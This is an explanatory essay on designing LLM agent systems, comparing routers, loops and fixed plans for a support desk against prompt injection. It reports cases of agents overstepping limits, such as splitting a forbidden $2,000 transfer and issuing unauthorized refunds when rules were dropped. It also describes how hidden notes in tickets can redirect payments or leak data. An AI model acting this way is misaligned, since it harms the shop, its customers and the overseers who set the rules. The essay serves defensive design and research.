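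*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic's account of its Research feature, reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which makes them more expensive to run. On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. But the comparison doesn't appear to have held the number of tokens constant, and in a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with a larger token budget might have closed some of the gap.

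Adding agents can also waste money. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues had AI systems translate a large physics program from Fortran to C++. Over 14 experiments, a simple loop with one agent writing and another reviewing translated about as many files as a more elaborate multi-agent workflow, at roughly a third of the cost per file. The experiments also varied the models and the software that ran them, which could also explain the difference. In the cheaper system, code enforced limits on tool calls and repeated failures.

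There is less evidence on delay. In the scheduling study, the multi-agent workflow took 43% more time than the single agent. But more model calls don't always mean a longer wait. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90%. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a study of customer support, left out ReAct loops because its researchers considered them too slow for live conversations. A loop that takes several minutes can still be fast enough for answering email.

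### Why small errors add up

Schluntz and Zhang warn that an agent's errors can compound. Suppose each step of a run succeeds 98% of the time, the run succeeds only if every step does, and errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance that a ten-step run succeeds is then

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

About 18 of every 100 emails would go wrong, even though each step looks reliable on its own. At 20 steps, the default maximum in smolagents, the success rate falls to 67%. A 95% success rate over ten steps would require about 99.5% reliability at each step.

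The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step workflow, which becomes more reliable when ordinary code that rarely fails replaces some of the model calls. If code handles seven steps without errors and the model handles the other three with a 98% success rate on each, the workflow succeeds about 94% of the time (0.98³).

The formula treats every error as final, but a loop can recover from some, such as a lookup that fails because the order number was mistyped. If the loop corrects half its errors without making new ones, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the success rate is about 98%.

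A model working in a loop can fix only the errors it can detect. *ArrivalBench* (2026) had models write data-processing programs, giving each model up to three attempts with feedback from a test on a fixed snapshot of the data. Feedback raised the pass rate on that test by as much as 32.5 percentage points. But when the final programs ran on data that arrived over time, the pass rate ranged from 7.0% to 79.2%, depending on the model. At the support desk, the model would see "Refund confirmed" whether it had paid the right customer or the wrong one. Even if it later noticed the mistake, it couldn't simply take the money back.

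Errors are rarely independent either. Suppose each of ten steps still fails 2% of the time, but all the failures come from the same two emails in every hundred, which the model gets wrong at every step. The other 98 runs succeed, so the success rate is 98%, not the 82% expected if errors were independent. If instead no run contains more than one error, each step fails on a different two runs per hundred, and only 80 succeed. A reliability of 98% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 80% to 98% for the whole run.

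Clustered errors raise the success rate in this calculation, but they make the remaining failures harder to fix. In the bank's dispute test, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph succeeded in 96% of runs, and 96% of the 50 cases succeeded all three times, so the same two cases failed in every run. If each run had an independent 96% chance of success, only about 88% of cases would have succeeded three times. Retrying those two cases would probably have wasted money, and a person would have had to look at them.

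Each step can also become less reliable as a job gets longer, because the model has more to keep track of. On the bank's longest disputes, the single agents completed between 45.6% and 70.2% of the required operations on average, but none of their runs met every requirement. The graph met every requirement in 70.2% to 91.2% of runs, depending on the model, though it did better on short disputes.

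### What developers deploy

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied what developers were using between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, of which 86 described systems in production or pilot use. They called all the systems agents, but 16 of the 20 teams had built structured workflows. One healthcare system, for example, always looked up a patient's insurance coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was necessary and then identified risks, while the model decided how to carry out each step. Only one team let its system explore freely, and that system ran in a sandbox.

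Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their systems ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. The interviewed teams kept runs short because problems were complex, the model's plans were unpredictable and long runs took time. Short runs also give errors fewer chances to accumulate. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, a four-step run succeeds about 92% of the time.

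The number of steps in a run doesn't show whether the developer or the agent chose them, although Pan and colleagues treat short runs as a sign of fixed workflows. An agent can choose four steps itself and then ask for approval, and some workflows in the study had more than 20 fixed subtasks. Developers who prefer fixed structure also don't necessarily prefer frameworks that supply it. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own code, although 61% of the deployed systems in the survey used a framework.

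Speed was less of an obstacle for these teams than for the customer support researchers. Two-thirds of the 53 respondents who answered the question could accept response times of minutes or longer, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. The teams could have used slower, more flexible designs but chose control because they wanted reliable results.

The study can't show that they were right. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and their systems used models from 2025 or earlier. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams also had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) on which to compare a workflow with a loop.

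## Does risk rise with each level?

The support desk's failures range from leaving an email for an employee to paying a stranger £5,000. A success rate counts each as one failure, so it can't show whether systems become more dangerous as the model decides more. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that they do become more dangerous, because risks to people grow as people give up control. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, the chipmaker NVIDIA argues instead that higher levels on its ladder make a system harder to predict but not inherently riskier, because most of the risk lies in the system's tools.

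### The case that risk rises with control

Mitchell and the other three authors worked at Hugging Face and adapted the ladder the company had published with smolagents. They kept four of its original five levels, replaced the multi-agent level with one for agents that write and run code, and added a column on who is in control.

| Level | People control | The system controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Everything | Nothing |
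| Router | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | What functions run | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | What functions exist | Which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything |

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. (Whether writing code really removes all human control is a separate question, since a developer can run the code in a sandbox.)

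Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with each level because people give up more control. Users give less input, developers write less of the code, and the system makes the decisions that people no longer make. Each loss of control adds ways for the system to cause harm that nobody foresaw or can stop. At the top level, Mitchell and colleagues find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and they conclude that developers should not build such agents. They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on how people take part.

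The starting claim links a higher level to less human control, but the two can change separately. If the shop sends the simple processor's drafts without having an employee check them, people give up a good deal of control, but the level stays the same. The shop could also raise the level and keep people in control by replacing the simple processor with an agent loop and having an employee approve every action.

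### Fourteen values

To support the claim that risk rises, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed writing about agents, including industry surveys, accounts of deployed systems and news articles. They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they bring. They drew a list of 14 values from these statements, such as accuracy, privacy and trust, and reasoned about how each would fare as the level rises. This conceptual method can identify ways harm might happen, but they didn't run systems at different levels or count accidents, so the review doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

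Later writers can easily overlook this distinction. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites the review for the observation that risks to people increase with autonomy, although the review offers this as a reasoned judgement.

Safety, security and privacy are the three values on which Mitchell and colleagues see the clearest rise in risk.

- **Safety:** actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful. Guardrails cover only what people anticipated, while the agent can keep creating processes outside them.
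- **Security:** at the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block contact with third parties. At the fifth, the agent can create openings that no developer foresaw.
- **Privacy:** an agent that acts for someone may need their calendar, contacts and messages, and the connections between these can make a breach worse.

On this account, security risk makes its largest jump at the top level, so the steps between levels may be far from equal.

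For other values, benefits and risks rise together. A more autonomous agent can assist people with less guidance, but it can also replace workers or lead users to rely on it too much. It can finish more tasks, but people may spend longer finding and fixing a chain of errors. It can find information that suits a particular user, but this can reinforce that user's prejudices. Mitchell and colleagues therefore don't claim that every value suffers as the level rises. On equity, their main text describes effects in both directions, but their appendix marks only a rising risk.

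The appendix, which describes each value at each level, also shows a weakness in the argument. It gives the simple processor "strictly limited data access" and a person who reviews each step, and it gives the fully autonomous agent unrestricted access to all available data. The ladder doesn't require either arrangement. A developer can put thousands of customer records into a simple processor's prompt, or give a code agent a sandbox with one file in it. Because data access in the appendix increases with the level, the comparison can't show how much of the extra risk comes from the model's control.

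One of their examples has the same problem. An agent connected to a bank account to make purchases could also empty the account. That is a good reason to worry about the connection, but a router whose paths include a payment could empty the account too.

Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. The case supports keeping a person between a computer's output and a drastic action. But those computers were dangerous because of what their output could set off, even though they contained no language model and would sit at the bottom of LangChain's ladder.

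### NVIDIA's security ladder

NVIDIA's ladder is based on two things an attacker needs: a way to get text into the system, and an effect further on that the text can trigger. It ranks systems by how hard it is for a developer to trace the routes from one to the other.

| Level | How calls follow one another | At the support desk | Main protection NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inference API | One request causes one model call | One call drafts a reply | Ordinary software security |
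| 1, deterministic system | Several calls in an order that neither the input nor the model's answers can change | A two-call chain | Arrange the steps so that untrusted text can't reach sensitive tools |
| 2, weakly autonomous system | The model chooses at fixed points, without loops | A router | Examine each path, separate or clean untrusted text, and consider manual approval |
| 3, fully autonomous system | The model decides freely what to call and when to finish | A loop over the six tools | Clean untrusted text, track where it goes, and consider manual approval |

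The sources use "fully autonomous" in three senses. NVIDIA applies it to an ordinary agent loop, while Mitchell and colleagues apply it only to systems that write code. Adewumi and colleagues reserve it for systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. The loop that refunded the broken kettle is fully autonomous only in NVIDIA's sense.

NVIDIA says the ladder in Hugging Face's smolagents combines the risk of using tools with the complexity of the path a program takes, which gives developers a quick way to judge a whole system. NVIDIA's own ladder separates the two so that developers can examine each in more detail. NVIDIA's description overstates what the Hugging Face ladder covers. That ladder records whether the model chooses a tool but not what the tool does, so a model that chooses a single weather lookup and a model that chooses a single refund both get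 two stars.

NVIDIA separates level from risk, so it can describe cases in which they diverge. A sensitive tool may be fairly safe in a fixed sequence if untrusted text can't reach it. A Level 3 system may be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and something checks its output before anyone uses it. NVIDIA counts a tool as sensitive if it acts with a user's authority or changes something physical, for example by making a purchase, sending an email or moving a robot. The desk's refund and email tools both qualify.

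NVIDIA treats level as more important in its other publications. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk to security specialists, repeats that the remaining risk lies mostly in tools, but also advises developers to "minimize autonomy wherever possible". NVIDIA also assesses the risk of its own AI models by three criteria: capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. These positions are compatible if level affects how well a developer can protect a sensitive tool. For example, a loop that can pay refunds needs such protection, but the loop also makes the protection harder to provide. Protection matters little if the loop can't reach anything sensitive.

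### Counting the paths

Suppose the desk is a workflow in which the model makes three yes/no decisions: whether to search past tickets, whether the customer wants a refund, and whether an employee should see the draft. Each decision at most doubles the number of paths, so there are at most eight. A developer can draw all eight and check whether text from the email can influence a payment on any of them.

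For the loop over six tools, the earlier figure of about 60 million sequences covered only runs of exactly ten calls. Counting every run of one to ten calls gives

6 + 6² + 6³ + … + 6¹⁰ = 72,559,410.

A developer who spent one second on each sequence would need more than two years to review them all. With up to 20 calls, there are about 4.4 quadrillion sequences. These counts leave out the inputs, so a £35 refund and a £3,500 refund count as the same step.

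NVIDIA places loops on their own level because of this growth. In its ladder, it also explains why a second decision point matters less than a loop. Adding a fourth yes/no decision to the workflow gives at most 16 paths, still few enough to list, but allowing an eleventh call in the loop adds more than 360 million sequences.

The count measures how much work it would take to check every path, not how likely any path is or what it can do. If the shop removes the refund tool, the developer knows, without checking the remaining paths, that none of them can call it.

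### Marking what untrusted text has touched

Where a developer can't check every path beforehand, the program can track untrusted text during the run. NVIDIA calls its method taint tracing. The program marks a run as soon as it takes in untrusted text, and from then on it either blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to authorise them again. Lynch and Harang's rule is "once tainted, always untrusted", so the mark spreads to every later model call, every tool that uses the results, and everything those tools produce.

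In a fixed sequence, the risk from untrusted text depends on when the text arrives. Suppose an employee asks an AI support desk to refund forty customers and then summarise their past tickets. If the sequence issues the refunds before reading the tickets, a note hidden in a ticket arrives too late to affect a payment. In a loop, the model could read a ticket and then issue another refund. It can use any tool after any other, so the note could affect how it uses all of them.

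The method helps less with the desk's usual work. The customer's email is untrusted and enters at the start, so the program marks the whole run before the model has done anything. An employee would then have to approve every refund, whether the system is a router or a loop. To avoid this, the shop would need a check strong enough to replace that approval, such as a refund tool that pays only the recorded price of a late or damaged order.

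NVIDIA recommends tracing untrusted text at Level 3, though it calls this "almost intractable" in the general case. The difficulty is predicting everywhere the text might go. During a run, the system takes only one of the 72 million possible sequences, and a program can update its marks on untrusted text after each step.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built by Microsoft researchers that labels individual pieces of data instead of the whole run. One label records whether a piece of data is trustworthy, and another records who may see it. Anything made from several pieces gets the most restrictive of their labels. Before a consequential tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against the developer's rules and blocks the call if it would break those rules.

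FIDES can also keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The program stores the text under a name, such as "ticket 12", and shows the planning model only the name. If the plan depends on the contents, a separate model without tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format. At the desk, this second model could answer only yes or no to whether the customer had already received a refund. A hidden note in the ticket might make that answer wrong, but it couldn't give the planning model an address to send customer records to.

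Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents face prompt injection. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in the set. When the rule checks were off, practical attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES, so the protection came from blocking the calls. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic loop when both used GPT-4o, because hiding text kept the run unmarked for longer.

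*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a limit of labels called "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless for making decisions. This is likely with a language model because any part of its prompt may have influenced any part of its answer.

More selective labels can miss an attack. A model might read the hidden note and issue a refund without repeating a word of it, so a program that looks for copied text would find nothing. Cai (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tool that also looks for changed wording, influence on decisions, and text that returns later from an agent's memory. On Cai's own test of 400 scenarios, it found substantially more flows from untrusted text to tools than FIDES did. But it works as an offline audit, so the shop could use it to find out why a refund went out, but not to prevent it.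 A developer has to choose between marking nearly everything, which leads to constant requests for approval, and marking selectively, which may let an attack through.

### A refund router and a read-only loop

Two versions of the desk test the opposing answers. In the refund router, the model still picks one of three paths, but the refund path now pays whatever amount is requested in the email. In the read-only loop, the model can use the three lookup tools up to ten times before it reports to an employee.

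| | Refund router | Read-only loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | One label | Every lookup, and when to stop |
| Hugging Face | One star | Two stars |
| NVIDIA | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Possible sequences | 3 | 88,572 |
| Worst direct result | Any amount of money leaves the shop | An employee gets a false or overly revealing report |

Both ladders rank the loop above the router, but most shop owners would fear the router more. A hidden note can empty the shop's account by changing one of the router's labels, while none of the loop's 88,572 sequences can make a payment. Restoring the price and date checks would remove most of the router's danger without changing its level.

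Risk also depends on the type of action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A refund to a fraudster is hard to recover whether a router, a loop or an employee approved it.

This comparison supports NVIDIA, but the read-only loop isn't harmless. NVIDIA expects misinformation to be the main risk from systems without sensitive tools, and a false report could persuade the employee to pay. The loop can also search other customers' records, which may leak through a channel missing from the list of tools. NVIDIA's example is software that displays formatted text. If the employee's screen automatically loads an image from a web address the model wrote, that address can carry a customer's details to whoever runs the website. Lynch and Harang warn developers that they probably have more tools than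 they think.

The comparison also doesn't refute everything Mitchell and colleagues claim. It shows that a system at a lower level can be more dangerous than a different system at a higher level, but they could reply that their claim is about giving one system more control while nothing else changes.

### Does level matter when the tools are the same?

Testing whether risk rises with each level requires changing who makes the decisions while keeping the rest of the system the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies this idea to the user's role, which it says developers can choose without changing an agent's capabilities or surroundings. A developer ladder allows the same kind of comparison between a router and a loop that have the same tools and permissions.

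Two systems with the same permissions can lose different amounts, because a loop can use a permission many times. Suppose the refund tool pays at most £50 per call. A router that calls it once per email can lose £50 on an email, while a loop that calls it 20 times can lose £1,000. If the limit is instead £50 in total per email, neither can lose more than that on one email.

Even then, if the loop can do everything the router can, its worst case is at least as bad. Its typical results could still be better. Suppose the router wrongly pays £50 on 20 of every 1,000 emails, a loss of £1,000. A loop that looks up the order before paying might avoid 15 of these mistakes and make five new ones, which would halve the loss. If it made 25 new ones instead, the loss would rise to £1,500. We can't tell which is more likely from either Mitchell and colleagues' reasoning or NVIDIA's.

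Experiments on related questions give some evidence. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a test of two models given the same requests and rules, with and without a tool for transferring money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. In one example, a model asked to transfer $2,000 refused when it didn't have the tool, but sent $1,000 twice when it did. When the models had the tool and the requests were ambiguously worded, Llama 3.1 broke the rules or tried to in 85% of cases, and Mistral 7B in 76%.

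Part of this gap is built into the test, since a model without the tool can't transfer anything. Adding the tool also moves the system up the ladder, so the result doesn't separate the tool's effect from the level's. Both models are old and much weaker than current ones. Still, the split payment shows why the shop's limit should apply to each email rather than each call.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, kept the level fixed. All their agents worked in a loop on legitimate tasks that they could complete without breaking any rule, and nobody attacked them. The researchers varied whether a forbidden action was available and whether the model could still see the rules or had only a summary of its earlier work that omitted the rules.

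| Forbidden action available? | Rules visible? | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9% |
| Yes | No | 55% |

The zeros follow from the definition of a violation, which required a forbidden action to take effect. In the other two rows, which are more informative, the agents had the same tools at the same level, but violations were about six times as common when the rules were missing. In ten other types of task, the agents broke the rules in 62% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none of 250 runs when the researchers restored them. In one of these tasks, customer refunds, agents without the rules made unauthorized payments in 12 of 25 runs.

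Tools therefore determine what harm is possible, but not how often it happens, which may depend indirectly on level. A long loop builds up more history than fits in the prompt, so the program has to summarise it, and a summary can leave out a rule. A router that calls the model once has nothing to summarise. Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary summaries lose them. When the summaries kept the rules, no violations occurred in 100 runs, which suggests that a developer can avoid this problem without giving up the loop.

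An older experiment points more directly towards Mitchell and colleagues' view. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, made malicious requests to a web-browsing agent and to the language model on its own. The model alone followed none of them, and the agent followed 46.6%. When the researchers added and removed parts of the agent, they found that two features of a loop, acting in several steps and seeing a record of earlier actions, both made it more compliant. One possible reason is that a model handling one small step at a time doesn't recognise the harmful plan behind them. But the model on its own had no browser, so this comparison didn't hold the tools equal either.

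None of these experiments both changes only who picks the next step and counts harmful actions. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) meets the first condition, but its task is translating old business software, and it doesn't count harmful actions. In the bank experiment by Luo and colleagues, fewer cases succeeded when the model could pick the next step, but a failed case wasn't necessarily harmful. For the support desk, a full test would give a router and a loop the same tools, the same limit per email and the same few thousand emails, some with hidden notes, and count wrong payments and leaked addresses.

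In practice, developers seldom change only the level. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that help run computer networks, describes systems that only read data at the lowest level and carry out changes at the highest. It also says that autonomy makes failures more severe, but presents this as a qualitative rule, not a measured one. If most systems follow this pattern, those at higher levels will do more damage on average, even if their permissions cause all of the extra damage. A developer who knows only a system's level could then reasonably guess that a loop is riskier than a router, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for the two versions of the desk.

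## What can be guaranteed when the steps are fixed in advance?

A developer can rule out some kinds of harm by design, although no experiment has yet measured whether a loop does more harm than a router with the same tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a system has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. The system's output must not do damage later either, for example by leaking private data or misleading another agent.

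Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including Google and IBM, doubted in June 2025 that a general-purpose agent could meet this standard with the current kind of language model. Developers can train a model to reject hostile instructions, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image-recognition models immune to doctored pictures, without success.

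"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six designs that each give up some flexibility for protection against such attacks. The protection comes from the program around the model, so it holds even when hostile text fools the model. One of the six, code-then-execute, has the model write its plan as a program, while the other five need no generated code.

### Five designs at the support desk

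The desk handles requests from customers, which are untrusted. It also handles employees' requests to do something with old tickets. Those requests are trustworthy, but untrusted text comes in later from the tickets.

The action selector, a router whose model gets no second turn, suits customers' emails. The model reads the email and picks from a list of prepared actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, but never receives the action's result. A note hidden in the email can change the model's choice, but only to another action on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the design immune to prompt injection, which is true only if every action on the list is safe no matter who triggers it. A refund action that checks the delivery date and pays the recorded price might qualify, but one that pays whatever amount the email requests would not. The list also limits honest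 customers, who can't get a reasonable request handled if the developer didn't foresee it.

Context minimization lets the model write a reply as well. The model turns the email into a short query, such as "delivery status, order 4471". The program runs the query, deletes the email from the prompt and has the model write the reply from what remains. A note hidden in the email could therefore make the model look up the wrong thing, but it could not make the model promise a refund, because the email is gone by the time the model writes the reply. To prevent the model from looking up another customer's order, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

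The deletion has to be thorough. In one of their examples, a medical chatbot deletes the patient's message but keeps the model's own summary of the symptoms, and a hostile instruction might survive in that summary. Replacing the summary with a form that has fixed fields prevents this, but the reply then ignores everything the form has no field for, such as a customer's second question.

Plan-then-execute suits employees' requests. Suppose an employee asks the desk to tell the customer on ticket 12 when a replacement kettle will arrive. The model plans four steps: read the ticket, look up the order, draft a reply and send it to the address in the shop's records. The program then runs them in order. The model chooses every tool before it reads the ticket, so a note in the ticket can't add a refund or a search for home addresses.

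*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts planning first with the ordinary agent loop, where each tool result goes into the prompt the model uses to pick its next action. But planning first doesn't help if the model bases its plan on the customer's email, because it has then read the untrusted text before planning.

Map-reduce handles many documents at once. An employee might ask which of 200 tickets report a faulty kettle. A separate model call without tools reads each ticket and may answer only yes or no, and ordinary code collects the results. Someone who writes a hostile ticket can get it wrongly included in the list or left off, which they could also do by lying about the kettle, but they can't affect the answers for the other 199.

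Willison's 2023 dual model design hides untrusted text from the planning model, much as FIDES does. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the text. If the plan needs the order number from ticket 12, the privileged model passes only a name for it, such as `$order`, to the lookup tool, and ordinary code fills in the number. The privileged model makes all the decisions about tools without reading the ticket, and the quarantined model controls only the contents of the named values.

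### What a fixed plan leaves open

A fixed plan determines which tools run but not everything that goes into them. In the ticket 12 example, the model drafts the reply after reading the ticket, so a hidden note can corrupt that reply, perhaps by making it promise a full refund, but can't cause a second email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends its user's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can alter the message to the boss but can't make the assistant send anything else.

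The same goes for any other input that the plan leaves blank. If the plan took the customer's address from the ticket rather than the shop's records, the note could redirect the reply. If the plan included a refund but didn't set the amount, the note could influence how much the shop pays. The dual model design has this weakness too, because the quarantined model can write a misleading draft or include any private data it has seen. The shop can limit the damage by showing the quarantined model only one customer's ticket and order.

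Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend that the program offer only the tools needed for the current step, so that a model adding up an order has a calculator but cannot send email. This restriction matters most when a step is itself an agent loop, which they allow. The plan still sets the order of the large steps, but within the loop the model chooses its tool calls after reading untrusted text, limited only by the tools available in that step. They also want a person to approve anything critical or irreversible.

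A fixed plan, like a fixed workflow, can't work around a mistyped order number unless it already includes another search. How much this matters depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant loses little, because untrusted messages should seldom determine which actions it takes. A database assistant loses more, because it can no longer use its results to decide whether to run another query.

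Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner revise a plan that has failed. But if the planner reads the failed step's output first, it chooses tools after reading untrusted text, and the new plan lacks the protection of the old one. A planner that receives only a fixed message from ordinary code, such as "order not found", can revise the plan without reading untrusted text.

### A comparison with an agent that never obeys

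Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for their designs by reasoning through examples. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives mathematical proofs about agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted text. The proofs run to roughly 31,600 lines, and Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified every step. An AI system helped write them, but this matters little because Isabelle would reject a faulty step. Isabelle can't check whether the definitions match real software, so the usefulness of the results depends on how realistic their assumptions are.

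A useful agent reveals some private data on purpose. A support desk agent, for example, tells customers where their parcels are, so a rule against ever revealing private data would stop it from working. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that differs only in that its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Both agents follow the same plan under the same monitor, an ordinary program that allows or denies each tool call and each reading of untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell two possible values of the private data apart, some message to the reference agent would also have let the attacker tell them apart.

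Suppose an assistant is allowed to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If hostile text makes it send the calendar, it still passes, because the attacker could have gotten the same information by requesting a meeting. If hostile text makes it reveal a password reset code, it fails, because no message would make the reference agent send that code.

The comparison can be too lenient. For example, a plan might let a stranger guess a four-digit code and answer only right or wrong. Finding the code could take 9,999 guesses, but an injection that revealed it at once would still pass the comparison, because the reference agent also lets an attacker distinguish any two codes, given the right guess. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects such cases, and the main theorem also holds for that version.

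That theorem concerns what Dongol calls a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and it never gives them back. Dongol proves that any plan run this way is relatively secure, whichever pieces of text the model mistakes for instructions. The main conditions are these:

- Each time the model obeys hostile text, it makes a single tool call and doesn't run a whole program.
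- The moments at which it obeys don't depend on private data or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that leave the system, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
- Every tool call and every reading of untrusted text goes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't write to sources that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations doesn't qualify.
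- The run ends. For a system that runs indefinitely, Dongol needs the further assumption that the model doesn't go on obeying hostile text for ever.

A fence would work well if an employee wanted a summary of a ticket, because the plan needs no email or refund tool after the program reads the ticket. But it would make the desk useless for answering customers automatically, because the program would lose its email tool as soon as it read a customer's email. Dongol acknowledges this limitation. A monitor that denies every call also passes the test, so a developer has to check separately that the system still does its job.

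The proofs also cover only leaks. Dongol leaves out cases in which hostile text makes an agent act without revealing anything, such as by issuing a wrongful refund. A fence that withdraws the refund tool would still prevent the payment. For the other safeguards Dongol examines, a verdict of "secure" doesn't rule out a wrongful refund.

### The 25 example agents

Dongol applies the comparison to 25 small agents, each built to isolate one safeguard or weakness. Ten come out as secure, nine leak, and the verdict for the other six depends on circumstances such as whether the attacker can see refusals. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the injection used in the example. The pairs in the table, adapted to the support desk, show how a safeguard can succeed or fail depending on its timing or scope.

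| Safeguard | Arrangement that leaks | Arrangement that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the email tool | After the model has read the customer's email | Before the model reads it |
| Allow one outgoing email | The injected email uses up the allowance | The planned email goes out before the model reads untrusted text |
| Ask for approval | The employee approves the use of the email tool | The employee approves the exact email |
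| Handle one email after another | Tools return while the previous email is still in the prompt | Tools return only when the model starts a fresh session |

Approving the exact email suits the desk's usual work, because the desk can then reply after reading a customer's message. (An attacker who can measure the timing of replies may still learn a little.) Microsoft's basic approval step works similarly, since it shows the employee the tool and its inputs. Its newer harness also has an option to stop requesting approval for a tool. Using that option is closer to approving the tool itself, which leaks information in Dongol's example.

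Even exact approval depends on the employee noticing if something is wrong with the reply. In the proof, the approved reply comes from a trusted person, but at the desk it may have been drafted by a model that has read the hidden note.

One mixed verdict concerns a common defence that marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Dongol finds that this prevents leaks only if the model ignores instructions in the marked text, and the proof can't establish whether a real model will. In the dual model design, without further checks, the quarantined model can put private data into an answer that the plan then sends. A monitor that blocks every outgoing message containing private data stops this leak, but it also blocks the honest reply.

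Dongol's work doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every tool call, such as the desk's ordinary loop. That loop has no plan made before it first reads untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. A developer can still withdraw tools from a loop, as NVIDIA's taint tracing does, but Dongol's theorem doesn't show that the loop is then free of leaks.

### Do models now resist injection well enough?

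A developer might object that these restrictions are becoming less necessary, because newer models follow hostile text much less often. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are the best evidence for this view. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

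PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* has rates for newer models working as agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
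| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the table supports that claim. However, 34.9% of attacks succeeded across the 21 models PromptArmor originally tested. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its results for the best models are fairly reassuring.

These tests show progress, but they don't provide a guarantee. Opus 5's attack success rate is 0%, 0.2% or 10.0%, depending on the test. The tests use different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts, and a shop doesn't know which of them its attackers will resemble. Even zero successes in 129 cases is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 2.3%, if the cases were a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Real attacks aren't a random sample, because attackers repeat the ones that work.

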